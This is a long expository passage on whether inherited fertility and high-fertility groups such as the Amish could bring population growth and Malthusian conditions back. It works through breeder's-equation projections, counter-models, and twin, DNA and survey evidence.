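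Output would hit this barrier long before a million years had passed. If it doubled every century, it would be 10⁷⁰ times its present size after about 23,000 years. If it grew at 3 per cent a year, it would reach that size in about 5,500 years. Every atom in the galaxy would then have to produce as much as the whole world economy does today.

Better designs could in principle keep adding value to the same material, so a limit on atoms need not limit output. Hanson accepts this, but he expects useful discoveries to run short, and he thinks that minds like ours can gain only so much from finer designs. That last judgement is about psychology and could be wrong, but even a large error would not delay the limit for long. If better designs let each atom yield a billion times more, output that doubled every century would use up the improvement in another 3,000 years.

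Settling other stars would not solve the problem either. As Bostrom points out, even a civilisation that expanded in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources much more slowly than an unchecked population can grow. The volume of a sphere that has been expanding at constant speed for *t* years grows by about 3/*t* a year:

- 3 per cent a year after 100 years
- 0.3 per cent after 1,000 years
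- 0.03 per cent after 10,000 years

A population that kept growing at 1 per cent a year would be growing faster than its territory after 300 years.

By this arithmetic, output cannot keep growing faster than population forever, so people can stay rich permanently only by restraining population growth. This does not mean they will become poor, since a population of constant size could live well for a very long time on constant output.

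### The argument in steps

Darwin, Hardin, Bostrom and Hanson stress different points, but a full argument for a Malthusian return has five premises:

1. **Variation.** People differ in their growth disposition, a lasting tendency to turn resources into more of their own kind.
2. **Inheritance.** Children tend to keep their parents' growth disposition, through genes, upbringing or both.
3. **Differences in growth.** People with a stronger growth disposition have more descendants over many generations, not just more children.
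4. **Finite resources.** Output cannot grow for ever as fast as the fastest-growing groups can.
5. **No enforced limit.** Nobody stops those groups from growing.

If the premises about variation, inheritance and growth are true, the fastest-growing groups make up more and more of the population, and its overall growth rate approaches theirs. Because resources are finite, output eventually grows more slowly than the population, and income per head falls. Without an enforced limit on population growth, income keeps falling until it reaches subsistence, the level at which parents can raise only enough children to replace themselves.

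Parents might refuse to have children unless they can give them a decent standard of living, which would keep subsistence income high. Darwin thought this unlikely to last, because there is no absolute standard for parents to apply. People used to a hard life will raise children in conditions that others would find unbearable. If they pass on their tolerance for hardship, selection will favour them, and the standard will gradually fall.

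People who make this argument disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Darwin thought that general prosperity would end, while Hanson expects our descendants to be poor but "basically happy". They disagree about how people would feel with little to spare, which doesn't affect whether the argument's premises are true.

### How a small minority becomes a majority

A simple example shows how quickly this kind of selection can take effect. In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 10,000 belong to a group that grows by 3 per cent a year, slightly faster than the rate Malthus estimated for the young United States. Everyone else has just enough children to keep their numbers constant.

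| Year | The group | Everyone else | Group's share | Growth of whole population per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 192,000 | 9,990,000 | 1.9% | 0.06% |
| 150 | 843,000 | 9,990,000 | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 3,694,000 | 9,990,000 | 27% | 0.8% |
| 234 | 10,090,000 | 9,990,000 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 70,985,000 | 9,990,000 | 88% | 2.6% |

The group needs to multiply 999-fold to equal everyone else. At 3 per cent a year this takes ln 999 ÷ ln 1.03, or about 234 years. For the first century the group would hardly affect national averages, because it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to population growth, but after another two centuries it makes up most of the country.

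The group's initial size matters much less than its growth rate. If it started with 1,000 people instead of 10,000, it would need about 78 more years to catch up. If it grew at 1 per cent a year instead of 3, it would need almost 700 years instead of 234. If the rest of the population shrank by half a per cent a year, as some rich countries may soon do, the group growing at 3 per cent would catch up in 200 years.

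A growth rate of 3 per cent a year is high but well within human limits. If mothers are 28 on average when their children are born, this rate requires a little more than four and a half surviving children per woman, about half the Hutterite average of nine births that Bostrom cites. It is harder to assume that every child stays in the group and has as many children as its parents did. With families of this size, the group would stop growing if about 56 per cent of each generation left.

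This growth cannot continue indefinitely. After a thousand years, the original 10,000 people would have nearly 70 million billion descendants. The two sides disagree about whether rising deaths and poverty will end the growth or whether people will choose, or be made, to have fewer children.

### Which premise each critic rejects

Hardly anyone denies that people differ in how many children they want, but there is doubt about why. If people have small families mainly because schooling is expensive and women's time is valuable, as Hillard Kaplan and many economists hold, then much of the difference in family size reflects circumstances. If a large family moved to the city, its descendants might have smaller families too, which would leave little inherited variation for selection to act on.

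Most of the serious disagreement is about inheritance. Osborn rejected Darwin's claim that contraception would slowly change human instincts, and he expected people to limit their numbers voluntarily. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's theory of imitation gives another reason to doubt that claim. If children copy successful strangers, parents with eight children may raise children who want two. Children from large families would then keep joining the small-family majority, and large families would never replace it.

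Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick claim that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1 births per woman. Even if they are right, natural selection could still raise fertility in the long run, because it does not work through wages or prices. Anyone who uses their claim to predict that fertility will stay low must also hold that fertility is too weakly inherited for selection to matter.

People who believe that small families leave more descendants in the end deny the premise about differences in growth. Hardin would have agreed with them about birds and about societies where the children of poor parents starve, but the Swedish and American evidence is against them in rich societies.

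Technological optimists reject the premise that resources are finite. Hardin admitted that this view could be defended, but he thought it reckless to act on it. He also cited the physicist J. H. Fremlin, who had calculated that even unlimited energy would not remove the limit to growth, because a growing population must still get rid of its waste heat. Output could easily outpace even a fast-growing minority for a few centuries, but Hanson's arithmetic makes the optimists' position very hard to defend over the thousands of years that Darwin had in mind.

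Hardin accepted the rest of the argument but wanted an enforced limit. He concluded that people must give up the freedom to have as many children as they like, through what he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Bostrom looks to a singleton, his word for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Beryl Crowe replied to Hardin in 1969 that Americans no longer shared the values they would need to agree on such coercion, and that a state could not impose it on a tenth of its people if they actively resisted. The Spectator reports that Darwin regarded man as a wild animal, not a domesticated one. The distinction matters here because farmers decide which of their animals breed, while no one decides this for people. Hanson adds that partial limits could make matters worse, because they would favour whoever was best at evading them.

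Keith Stanovich thinks that people should put their own good before the spread of their genes, and he can hold that view while accepting every premise of the argument. Hanson replies that defying evolution does not stop it, because selection requires only that people differ and that some leave more successors. Both can be right, since a person may have excellent reasons for having one child even if the population comes to consist mostly of people whom those reasons did not persuade.

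The five premises leave out an assumption that Bostrom states openly when he imagines present conditions frozen. Selection can spread a growth disposition only if the same disposition keeps producing large families for long enough. A dislike of the pill would do little to raise fertility if people later controlled births by other means, and a religious rule that produced eight children on a farm may produce three in a city. Darwin's inborn wish for children would face many such changes over hundreds of generations. A belief that parents teach to nearly all their children would face far fewer, since a tiny group growing at 3 per cent a year needs only eight or nine generations to become the majority.

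## Whether inherited family size must raise fertility again

People who grew up in large families tend to have somewhat more children than people who did not. Both critics and defenders of the predicted Malthusian return accept this. They disagree about whether such a modest correlation can raise the fertility of a whole population or can persist indefinitely alongside low and falling birth rates.

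### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict how fast a herd will improve with a simple rule:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the animals that become parents and the average of the whole herd. Heritability, the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences, determines how much of the gap reaches the offspring. Suppose a herd averages 30 litres of milk a day, the farmer breeds only from stock that averages 40, and heritability is 0.3. The next generation will average 33 litres. The other 7 litres of the parents' advantage came from feed, health and luck, which calves do not inherit. (Textbooks write heritability as *h*², but the symbol stands for the share itself, so the 0.3 goes in unsquared.)

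Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, applied this rule to human family size. Selection happens here without a breeder, because a woman with four children supplies four times as many members of the next generation as a woman with one. The selection differential is therefore the average size of the family a child comes from minus the average number of children a woman has.

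To measure this gap, one must know how family sizes vary. Collins and Page assume a Poisson distribution, the pattern that random, independent births would produce. If women have two children on average, 1,000 women will have families of these sizes:

| Children per woman | Women | Children in such families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 | 0 |
| 1 | 271 | 271 |
| 2 | 271 | 541 |
| 3 | 180 | 541 |
| 4 | 90 | 361 |
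| 5 | 36 | 180 |
| 6 or more | 17 | 105 |

The average woman has two children, but the average child comes from a family of three, because 135 of the women have no children and the 143 with four or more supply almost a third of the next generation. The two averages differ by one child, so with a heritability of 0.3 the next generation will average 2.3 children each.

The average child's family is larger than the average woman's by the variance of family size divided by its mean. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the gap is one child at any level of fertility. Where women average six children, for example, the average child comes from a family of seven. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, whatever its starting level. Collins and Page take a generation as thirty years, which makes the rise 0.05 children every five years. At that pace a country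 with 1.5 children per woman would return to replacement in about sixty years, and South Korea, which had 0.72 in 2023, in about 140.

The constant rise depends on the Poisson assumption. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?*, Robert VerBruggen regrets that Collins and Page did not use each country's actual distribution, although he notes that research has found the Poisson pattern to be a good fit. If every woman had exactly two children, fertility would not rise at all, because there would be no variation for selection to act on. If 10 per cent of women have no children, 20 per cent have one, 45 per cent two, 18 per cent three and 7 per cent four, the gap is about 0.55 and fertility rises by about 0.16 per generation, roughly half the standard figure. A small group with very large families makes the rise larger. If nine tenths of women average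 1.5 children and the rest average seven, with Poisson variation within each group, the gap is 2.3 and the rise is 0.7.

### What heritability adds by 2100

Collins and Page kept the United Nations' methods for projecting life expectancy, and fertility in countries still going through the transition. They changed only the fertility model for countries that have finished it. In the UN's model, fertility in these countries moves up and down around a long-run average, which the modellers infer from the 21 countries that finished first. Collins and Page replaced the pull towards this average with the breeder's equation and a heritability of 0.3, the middle of the 0.2 to 0.4 range that most studies find.

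| In 2100 | UN method | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility (children per woman) | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population | 660 million | about 800 million |
| North American population | about 500 million | 650 million |

World fertility still falls in this projection, from 2.52 in 2010–15, because many countries are partway through their transitions. Africa's figures hardly change. But the chance that world population stops growing this century is below 5 per cent, and Collins and Page see no particular reason to expect it to stabilise by itself after that.

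These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. Adding 0.05 at each of the seventeen five-year steps between 2010–15 and 2095–2100 gives 0.85, close to the difference of 0.82 between the two North American figures. The projection therefore shows how much a heritability of 0.3 would matter if nothing else changed, but it is not independent evidence that fertility will rise.

Other changes have so far matched or outweighed the predicted effect of heritability. In its 2024 revision the UN expects 10.2 billion people in 2100, 1.1 billion fewer than the 2019 baseline, so ordinary revisions have lowered the projection by as much as heritability raised it. Finland's fertility fell by almost 0.6 over the thirteen years to 2023. The breeder's equation would have added 0.13 over that period, so other influences must have lowered fertility by about 0.7, more than five times as much. An earlier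 forecast from the same line of work also failed over the short run. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards 2013) proposed that a rise in fertility then visible in the developed world was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels, but the rise did not last.

Neither failure refutes the breeder's equation, which describes one of several influences on fertility. But they show that this influence is weak over a decade or two. If it matters, it will be because it keeps acting in the same direction after other influences have stopped or reversed.

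Fertility above replacement is also a long way from Malthusian conditions. With 2.46 children per woman, Europe's population would grow by only about half a per cent a year, and a modern economy can easily grow faster than that. If fertility kept rising by 0.3 children per woman each generation after 2100, Europe's population growth would not reach 2 per cent a year until the 2230s.

### Inheritance that accumulates and inheritance that fades

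Collins and Page count only genetic inheritance, and the steady rise in fertility they project depends on that choice. When selection raises a population's average inherited disposition to have children, the next generation starts from the new average and selection raises it again. Mating mixes genes among families but doesn't lower that average.

When upbringing passes on family size, the rise in fertility can stop below replacement. Suppose a country has a fixed norm of 1.5 children, and people whose parents exceeded the norm exceed it themselves, on average, by three tenths as much. If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, average fertility rises from 1.5 to 1.80 in the first generation, then to 1.89 and 1.92, and it never passes 1.93. Each generation passes on only three tenths of its excess, so a great-grandmother's large family has little effect on the size of her great-grandchildren's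 families. A survey of parents and their children would still find as strong a resemblance as in the genetic case.

Collins and Page make some allowance for norms. They point out that when heritability is below one, children's family sizes move back towards their country's average, which reflects its norms. But in their equation the average rises every generation, so the norm rises as fast as fertility does. If a norm of small families stayed fixed, fertility would rise more slowly or stop rising, unless the genetic tendency towards larger families kept accumulating despite the norm.

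The assumption that heritability stays at 0.3 is harmless up to 2100, which is less than three generations away, but doubtful over centuries. Selection tends to use up genetic variation in traits that affect the number of descendants. Collins and Page say this is why studies find little heritable variation in fertility before the twentieth century. They argue that the transition created new variation to select on, because people with different genes responded differently to contraception, schooling and the other changes. Selection could use up this variation too, but only after genes for larger families had become nearly universal, so this is no reason to expect low fertility to last.

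Collins and Page treat fertility as the product of many traits, among them the wish for children, conscientiousness and the ability to attract a mate. If circumstances change again, a trait that leads to large families today may not do so a century from now, and selection would then have to start again on different traits.

### New ways of life

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, built a model in which this kind of restart is possible. Parents pass on to their children a preference for a way of life, but people can copy the way of life they actually lead from anyone around them. Four fifths of the population in the model begin with a hidden preference for a life with few children, according to Colleran's (2016) review of such models, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. As long as nobody leads such a life, nobody can copy it, and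 families stay large.

Once a few people live this way, others with the same preference quickly join them and average fertility drops. The people who still have large families are now those who want them even though they can see the alternative. If children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, the descendants of these people make up a growing share of the population, and fertility recovers. The model thus produces both a demographic transition and its reversal from the same assumptions.

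Kolk and colleagues also worked out what happens if new low-fertility ways of life continue to appear. In this version, a person can have several preferences that affect family size, and these may differ from their parents' preferences. Someone whose parents resisted one low-fertility way of life may adopt another. Low fertility can then persist if new ways of life appear quickly enough.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the speed matters. Everyone in a population has three children until a new way of life attracts 80 per cent of them. Those people have 1.6 children, while the rest still have three. Children take after their parents. In the right-hand column, another new way of life appears every three generations and attracts 80 per cent of those who still have large families.

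| Generation | One new way of life | A new one every three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.47 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.66 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 2.79 | 2.07 |
| 6 | 2.88 | 1.74 |

With a single change, fertility rises above two children within one generation and is nearly back to three after six. With repeated changes, it stays between 1.7 and 2.3, and the population in generation 6 is about 6 per cent smaller than in generation 0.

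Future fertility depends heavily on how many people each new way of life attracts. Collins and Page argue that resistance to such changes should build up, because the people whose numbers are growing have kept having large families despite reliable contraception, very low child mortality and paid work for women. To lower fertility again, a new influence would have to differ in kind from these. If the change in generation 3 won over 20 per cent of the large families rather than 80, fertility in that generation would be 2.30 instead of 1.77, and it would keep rising.

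Collins and Page still think new influences of this sort are plausible, such as robots and artificial intelligence that change who works, new reproductive medicine, and virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time with one another. Their simulations leave out all such changes, so they accept that fertility may rise later or more slowly than they project.

Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, doubt that low fertility can last, and natural selection is only one of their reasons. Demographers usually treat the fall in births as irreversible because it has happened wherever societies have modernised. Burger and DeLong object that evolutionary theory gives reason to question this assumption. They also suggest that a large, economically unequal population will find it hard to keep everyone to the same norm, and that modernisation demands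 ever more resources.

Their remark about norms supports the other models, since selection can act only if some people depart from the norm. The remark about resources suggests a different cause. If the schools, cities and careers that make small families attractive become too expensive to maintain, fertility could rise without any change in people's inherited dispositions. The transition would then reverse because societies had become poorer, whereas in the Malthusian argument population growth makes them poor.

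### A group that loses its children

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) made the most direct challenge to the argument from inheritance in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. They accept that some people have families above replacement size and that their children tend to do the same, but argue that this does not guarantee that the population will grow.

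Their model has two types of women. High types have more than one daughter each on average and low types have fewer than one, where one daughter per woman is exact replacement. A daughter keeps her mother's type with a fixed probability, the transmission rate, and otherwise switches. If no daughter of a low type ever becomes a high type, then the number of high types shrinks whenever

transmission rate × daughters per high type < 1.

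If high types have 1.2 daughters each and 80 per cent of those daughters are also high types, each high type has an average of 0.96 high-type daughters. Their numbers then fall by 4 per cent a generation, even though they have more children than they need to replace themselves.

Arenberg and colleagues then let daughters switch in both directions. In their example, high types have 1.2 daughters and keep 80 per cent, while low types have 0.33 daughters and keep 75 per cent. After some generations the mix of types settles down, and high types make up about three quarters of all women. Out of 1,000 women, 755 are then high types and 245 low types, and the next generation looks like this:

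| | Daughters | Become high types | Become low types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 755 high types | 906 | 725 | 181 |
| 245 low types | 81 | 20 | 61 |
| Total | 987 | 745 | 242 |

The population falls by about 1.3 per cent a generation and keeps falling. Daughters of high types average 1.03 daughters of their own, compared with 0.55 for daughters of low types, so a survey of this population would find a strong link between the fertility of mothers and daughters. Arenberg and colleagues think the key error in the literature is inferring future growth from such a link.

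The example is close to the line between decline and growth. By the formula in the appendix to Arenberg and colleagues, the population would stop shrinking if high types kept about 81.3 per cent of their daughters instead of 80. The low types' fertility is also extreme, since 0.33 daughters means about 0.7 children per woman, roughly South Korea's rate in 2023. If they had 0.7 daughters, close to Europe's present 1.4 children per woman, and nothing else changed, the population would grow by about 4 per cent a generation. The example proves that a population with inherited fertility and a high-fertility group can shrink, but not that this is the likelier outcome. Arenberg and colleagues say that the result depends on the model and the numbers put into it.

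Their condition is much easier to meet for groups with very large families. Without any recruits from outside, a group keeps growing only if it retains more than the following share of its daughters:

| Daughters per woman | Share the group must keep |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |

A group whose women have about six children each, three of them daughters, grows if it keeps just over a third of its children. If it keeps 40 per cent, it grows by a fifth every generation even though it loses most of its children.

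Such a group need not become the majority. Suppose it keeps 40 per cent of its daughters, and those who leave have 0.33 daughters each and never return. High types then settle at about a third of the population. The other two thirds live in small families, and most of them were born to high types and left. The total still grows by a fifth each generation, because the daughters who leave more than make up for the decline among small families. Selection can therefore bring growth back even if most people at any given time have few children, without one kind of human being replacing another as Hardin pictured.

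The fixed transmission rate is the assumption that most favours decline. If children leave a high-fertility group because they meet people who live differently, fewer should leave as those people become rare. Transmission would then rise as the group spreads, and a group that at first shrinks or barely grows could have a higher growth rate once it is large. Genetic inheritance also depends on the make-up of the population, since people with a rare trait mostly marry people who lack it. Arenberg and colleagues reply that decline does not require a fixed rate, because the population will shrink as long as the product of the transmission rate and the number of daughters eventually stays below one. They built versions in which the rate changes over time or with the share of high types, including one with two sexes, and found parameter values that lead to decline in each. These results show that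 decline is possible, but whether it happens depends on how quickly the losses slow as a group spreads, which cannot be learned from a model.

### Whether culture can reach every type

Both sides can accept the mathematics of all these models. A population will grow again if some group keeps its fertility high and retains enough of its children for long enough. The models cannot show whether any group will do so. Arenberg and colleagues argue that high fertility is not a fixed trait, citing falling family sizes in nearly every country and group they examined. If future high types have fewer than one daughter each, the population shrinks under any of the models, even one in which everyone ends up as a high type. Arenberg and colleagues also object that Collins and Page's model has no term for the number of children people want. After a country finishes its transition, fertility in that model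 can only rise, apart from random variation, but in most developed countries it has fallen over the past half-century.

The disagreement is about whether culture can keep lowering the fertility of every type. Under the breeder's equation, it would have to lower average fertility by 0.3 children per generation to offset selection. That is small compared with the declines of recent decades. Finland's fertility fell by nearly twice as much in thirteen years. But the reductions would have to continue for as long as heritable variation remained, and over ten generations they would total three children. People whose inherited dispositions would give them an average family today would then have hardly any children, and those who still had children would have dispositions that are very unusual in the present population.

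Robin Hanson expects a Malthusian return in the long run but is sceptical about an early one. In the Overcoming Bias post *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that selection should be strong enough to reverse population decline now, when it did not visibly reverse the decline of ancient empires such as Greece and Rome or the fertility declines of the last few centuries. One of the two people who wrote the 2019 paper replied beneath the post that the objection was fair, but that anyone who expects a lasting decline still has to explain how culture can counteract an effect that accumulates.

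The historical objection is weaker for the ancient world than for the recent past. If fertility had little heritable variation before the transition, selection could have had little effect on it in the Roman Empire. Fertility did have heritable variation in the twentieth century, and it fell anyway. Hanson also doubts that a high-fertility group would stay the same after replacing everybody else. He expects its culture to drift too, unless that culture is better than ours at limiting change. Its members might then start having small families for reasons nobody has yet thought of.

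To keep the population from growing again, culture must reach every group, or at least keep each one's losses above the threshold. Growth can return if a single group escapes, but that group must keep escaping for many generations while its numbers and its contacts with the rest of society increase. Arenberg and colleagues accept that groups with high fertility and low enough losses may still arise. Their argument is a good reason not to count on inheritance to bring births back over the next century. It is much weaker over the thousands of years that Charles Galton Darwin considered, because new groups will keep forming and only one of them has to succeed.

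## What has happened to large families and high-fertility groups

Large families can bring population growth back only if children resemble their parents strongly enough in how many children they have, and if today's large families and high-fertility groups keep having many children. Studies of twins, DNA and a century of birth records give fairly good evidence on both points. People inherit part of their tendency to have many or few children. But large families have shrunk almost everywhere, and only a few strict religious groups have kept growing fast.

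### What twins show

Parents pass on a religion, a neighbourhood and a level of schooling as well as genes. Comparing twins helps to separate these influences. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in family size than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason.

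Denmark has records of nearly every twin pair born since 1870. *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility* (Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues, 2001) studied the pairs born between 1953 and 1959. The correlation in number of children was about 0.30 for identical twins and 0.13 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.34, and the paper's full model estimated about 0.30. The shared home had no measurable effect. If it had, fraternal twins would have been more alike. The other 70 per cent of the variation came from things that differ even between twins, such as whom they married, and from chance.

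The heritability of fertility has not always been this high. Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999), in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, compared Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910 with those born between 1953 and 1964. Among women in the older group, heritability rose from close to zero before the transition to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, found that it then fell almost to zero and rose again among people who had their children after the 1960s.

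The sociologist Richard Udry predicted that genes would influence family size more once people could choose how many children to have. Where custom determines when people marry and couples don't limit births, someone with an inborn preference for a small family can do little about it. Evidence from the Dutch province of Zeeland fits his prediction. Among 100,000 pairs of siblings born there between 1810 and 1870, the heritability of fertility rose during the transition, mostly among women in towns and in places with a liberal religious climate.

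Studies of parents and children agree with the twin studies. Beaujouan and Solaz (2019), in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, report that the link between parents' and children's family sizes was negligible in most populations that did not limit births, and became positive during the transition. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, found a positive link in 46 populations from 28 developed countries, though it no longer seems to be getting stronger.

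Data on grandparents can help separate the effects of genes and upbringing. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher found that women in the British aristocracy had 0.21 more children for each extra child their mother had had, and 0.11 more for each extra child their grandmother had had. If parents passed on family size only by example, the grandmother's influence should have been about 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.04. Genetic influence halves with each generation, so inheritance through genes would predict 0.105. Fisher concluded that the inheritance was almost entirely biological and put heritability at 0.4. But an estate or a religion can stay in a family for generations, which would also keep the grandmother's influence high.

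### What DNA shows

Some pairs of unrelated people share slightly more DNA than others by chance. If family size is heritable, those pairs should have more similar numbers of children. Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, tested this on 6,758 British and Dutch women. Common genetic variants explained 10 per cent of the variation in number of children, with a margin of error from about zero to 20 per cent. They explained 15 per cent of the variation in age at first birth.

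| People | Method | Heritability of number of children |
|---|---|---|
| Danish women born 1880–90 | twins | 0.43 |
| Swedes born 1915–29 | twins | 0.24 |
| Danish men born 1953–59 | twins | 0.28 |
| British and Dutch women, mostly born mid-century | common variants | 0.10 |

The DNA method misses rare variants, so it underestimates the heritability of fertility. Twin studies may overestimate it if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. Heritability in rich countries probably lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the value of 0.3 that Collins and Page used to project fertility to 2100 is at the upper end.

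Their projection also assumes more variation in family size than the British and Dutch data show. They assumed that the average child comes from a family one child larger than the average woman's. Among the British women over 45 in the DNA study, who had 2.07 children on average, the spread of family sizes implies a gap of 0.71. Among the Dutch women it was 0.64. With these smaller gaps and a heritability of 0.3, fertility would rise by about 0.2 children per generation instead of 0.3, and a country with 1.5 children per woman would need about ninety years to return to replacement instead of sixty. With a heritability of 0.1, it would need about nine generations.

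Genes also influence family size in ways other than through the wish for children. *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success* (2023) used data on 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 regions of the genome linked to the number of children or to childlessness. Some of these regions affect puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis and the age of menopause. Kohler and Rodgers (2003), in *Education, Fertility, and Heritability*, point out that genes can also act through people's marriage prospects and career plans.

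Still, Charles Galton Darwin was right that the wish for children varies partly for genetic reasons. Rodgers and colleagues asked the Danish twins when they had first tried to have a child. The heritability of age at first attempt was 0.52 for women and 0.35 for men, higher than that of the number of children they had. But the genes behind early attempts accounted for only about a tenth of the genetic variation in final family size, so wanting to start a family early is not the same as wanting a large one.

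### What heritability cannot predict

Heritability describes the differences between people in one place at one time, so the average can change a lot while heritability stays high. Height is strongly heritable, yet people in rich countries became much taller over the last century because they ate better and had fewer diseases. Among Danish twins, family size was most heritable in the generations whose families were shrinking.

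After the 1970s, the average age at first birth rose by four or five years across almost all of Europe and in the United States, even though selection favored earlier births. In the British and Dutch data, genes associated with an earlier first birth are also associated with having more children, so selection alone should have lowered the age over generations. Tropf and colleagues call the rise an "evolutionary override" by the environment. Schooling, contraception and women's careers had a much larger effect than selection.

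Selection can raise fertility over many generations only if the same genes also keep leading to large families, and so far they seem not to. Tropf, Lee and colleagues, in *Mega-analysis quantifies 'hidden heritability' due to heterogeneity*, combined DNA from 35,062 people in seven populations. Genes predicted differences in height as well across populations as within them. For number of children, 75 per cent of the heritability disappeared when the populations were pooled. People rarely miscount their children, so the most likely explanation is that a gene that leads to a large family in one setting has little effect, or the opposite effect, in another. If so, selection has to start again when circumstances change.

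This weakens the genetic argument for a return to growth but doesn't refute it. The objection holds only if social change keeps altering which genes affect fertility. If society stayed much the same for several centuries, selection could act on the same genes throughout.

### Falling fertility in almost every large-family group

Arenberg and colleagues studied populations that still have large families, using household surveys from 48 mostly poor or middle-income countries that together have nearly 45 per cent of the world's people and 60 per cent of its births. They compared how many children women had by age 30 across five-year birth groups, from the early 1950s to the late 1980s. The number fell in 46 of the 48 countries. Later childbearing could also cause such a fall, but in the generations old enough to check, the number of children women had by older ages fell too.

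Indian women can be split into sixteen groups by region, by whether they live in a town or the countryside, by whether they are Muslim and by whether they have been to school. Fertility fell in all sixteen, including the groups with the largest families.

These surveys show that no large population has been immune to falling fertility so far. They are a weaker test of selection than they look, because most of the countries were still going through the transition, and Collins and Page also expect fertility to fall until the transition ends. The surveys also cannot show where fertility will stop falling.

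The United States finished its transition long ago, so it is a better test. Religious Americans have more children than others, and writers who expect a return to growth often cite them. Between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, the average number of children fell by about 20 per cent, both among women who attended services and among those who did not. Religious women therefore kept their relative advantage in fertility, which is what selection acts on.

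Religious Americans lost ground because many of their children left religion. The share of Americans who said they were religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019, a period of about one generation. Suppose, for simplicity, that religious women had 2.4 children and other women 2.0. If every child had kept the parents' outlook, the religious share would have grown to about 61 per cent. A fall to 43 per cent means that, on balance, about three in ten children of religious parents left. Each religious woman then had about 0.8 daughters who stayed religious, and a group with fewer than one such daughter per woman shrinks even if its families are larger than its neighbours'. Immigration and changes in what people mean by "religious" make the estimate rough, but only a very large error would turn the loss into a gain.

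### How much inheritance has raised births so far

Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, provides the most direct estimate. He used surveys in 40 developing countries in which women listed their siblings and their own children, and compared actual fertility with what it would have been if every family of origin had counted equally, however many daughters it raised.

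For example, one mother has a single daughter, who has two children, and another has three daughters, who have three children each. The four daughters average 2.75 children. If the two families counted equally, the average would be 2.5, so the larger family's extra weight raises fertility by 10 per cent.

In Vogl's data this effect was close to zero where women had more than four children on average. Where they had fewer than three, it raised fertility by about 4 per cent, and by 6 to 10 per cent in the most pronounced cases. In a country with 2.5 children per woman, a 4 per cent increase is a tenth of a child, about a third of what the breeder's equation predicts for one generation with Collins and Page's numbers and far less than the fall in fertility over the same period. Vogl concludes that inheritance slows the decline a little but is not the main force behind the change in fertility.

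The effect is small partly because the link between parents' and children's family sizes broke down as the transition began. Richer and better-educated parents used to have the most children, and those children stayed in school longer. When educated women started to have small families, the daughters of the largest families were among the first to do so. In Bolivia, among women born just after the Second World War, the number of siblings a woman had made no difference to how many children she had by the age of 25. Among women born three decades later, each extra sibling was associated with 0.08 more children. By then large families were poorer, and their daughters left school earlier.

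The link may strengthen further as more countries complete the transition, which would support the prediction of a return to growth. But in Bolivia, changes in schooling explain more than half of the increase. A family that has many children because its daughters leave school at fourteen has no lasting disposition to grow, and its granddaughters may have two children each if they stay in school until eighteen.

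Denmark seems to show a larger effect. Among people born there in 1968 and 1969, the 8.8 per cent with at least four siblings had 15.1 per cent of the cohort's babies up to the end of 1994. But nobody in the cohort was older than 26 by then, so part of the difference may come from people from large families having children earlier.

### Amish, Hutterites and Haredim

National averages could hide a small group that continues to have large families and whose children stay in the group. The three groups discussed most often are the Amish, the Hutterites and the Haredim. The Amish are Christian communities in North America that restrict technology and end schooling at about fourteen. The Hutterites share their property and live in farming colonies on the northern plains. The Haredim are strictly Orthodox Jews, most of whom live in Israel and the United States.

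The Amish are the strongest case for a return to growth. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, which estimates their numbers every year, put them at about 178,000 in 2000 and about 410,000 in 2025. They grew by 3.4 per cent a year, a rate that doubles the population in just over twenty years. Amish women have about six or seven children, and roughly 85 per cent of the children join the church as adults. If mothers are 28 on average when their children are born, growth of 3.4 per cent a year requires each woman to have about two and a half daughters who stay Amish. Six children means about three daughters, and if 85 per cent of them stay, that is almost exactly the number required.

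The Amish population would keep growing until fertility fell to about 2.5 children per woman at current retention, or until two thirds of children left the community at current fertility. At its present growth rate, it would match today's US population in about two hundred years.

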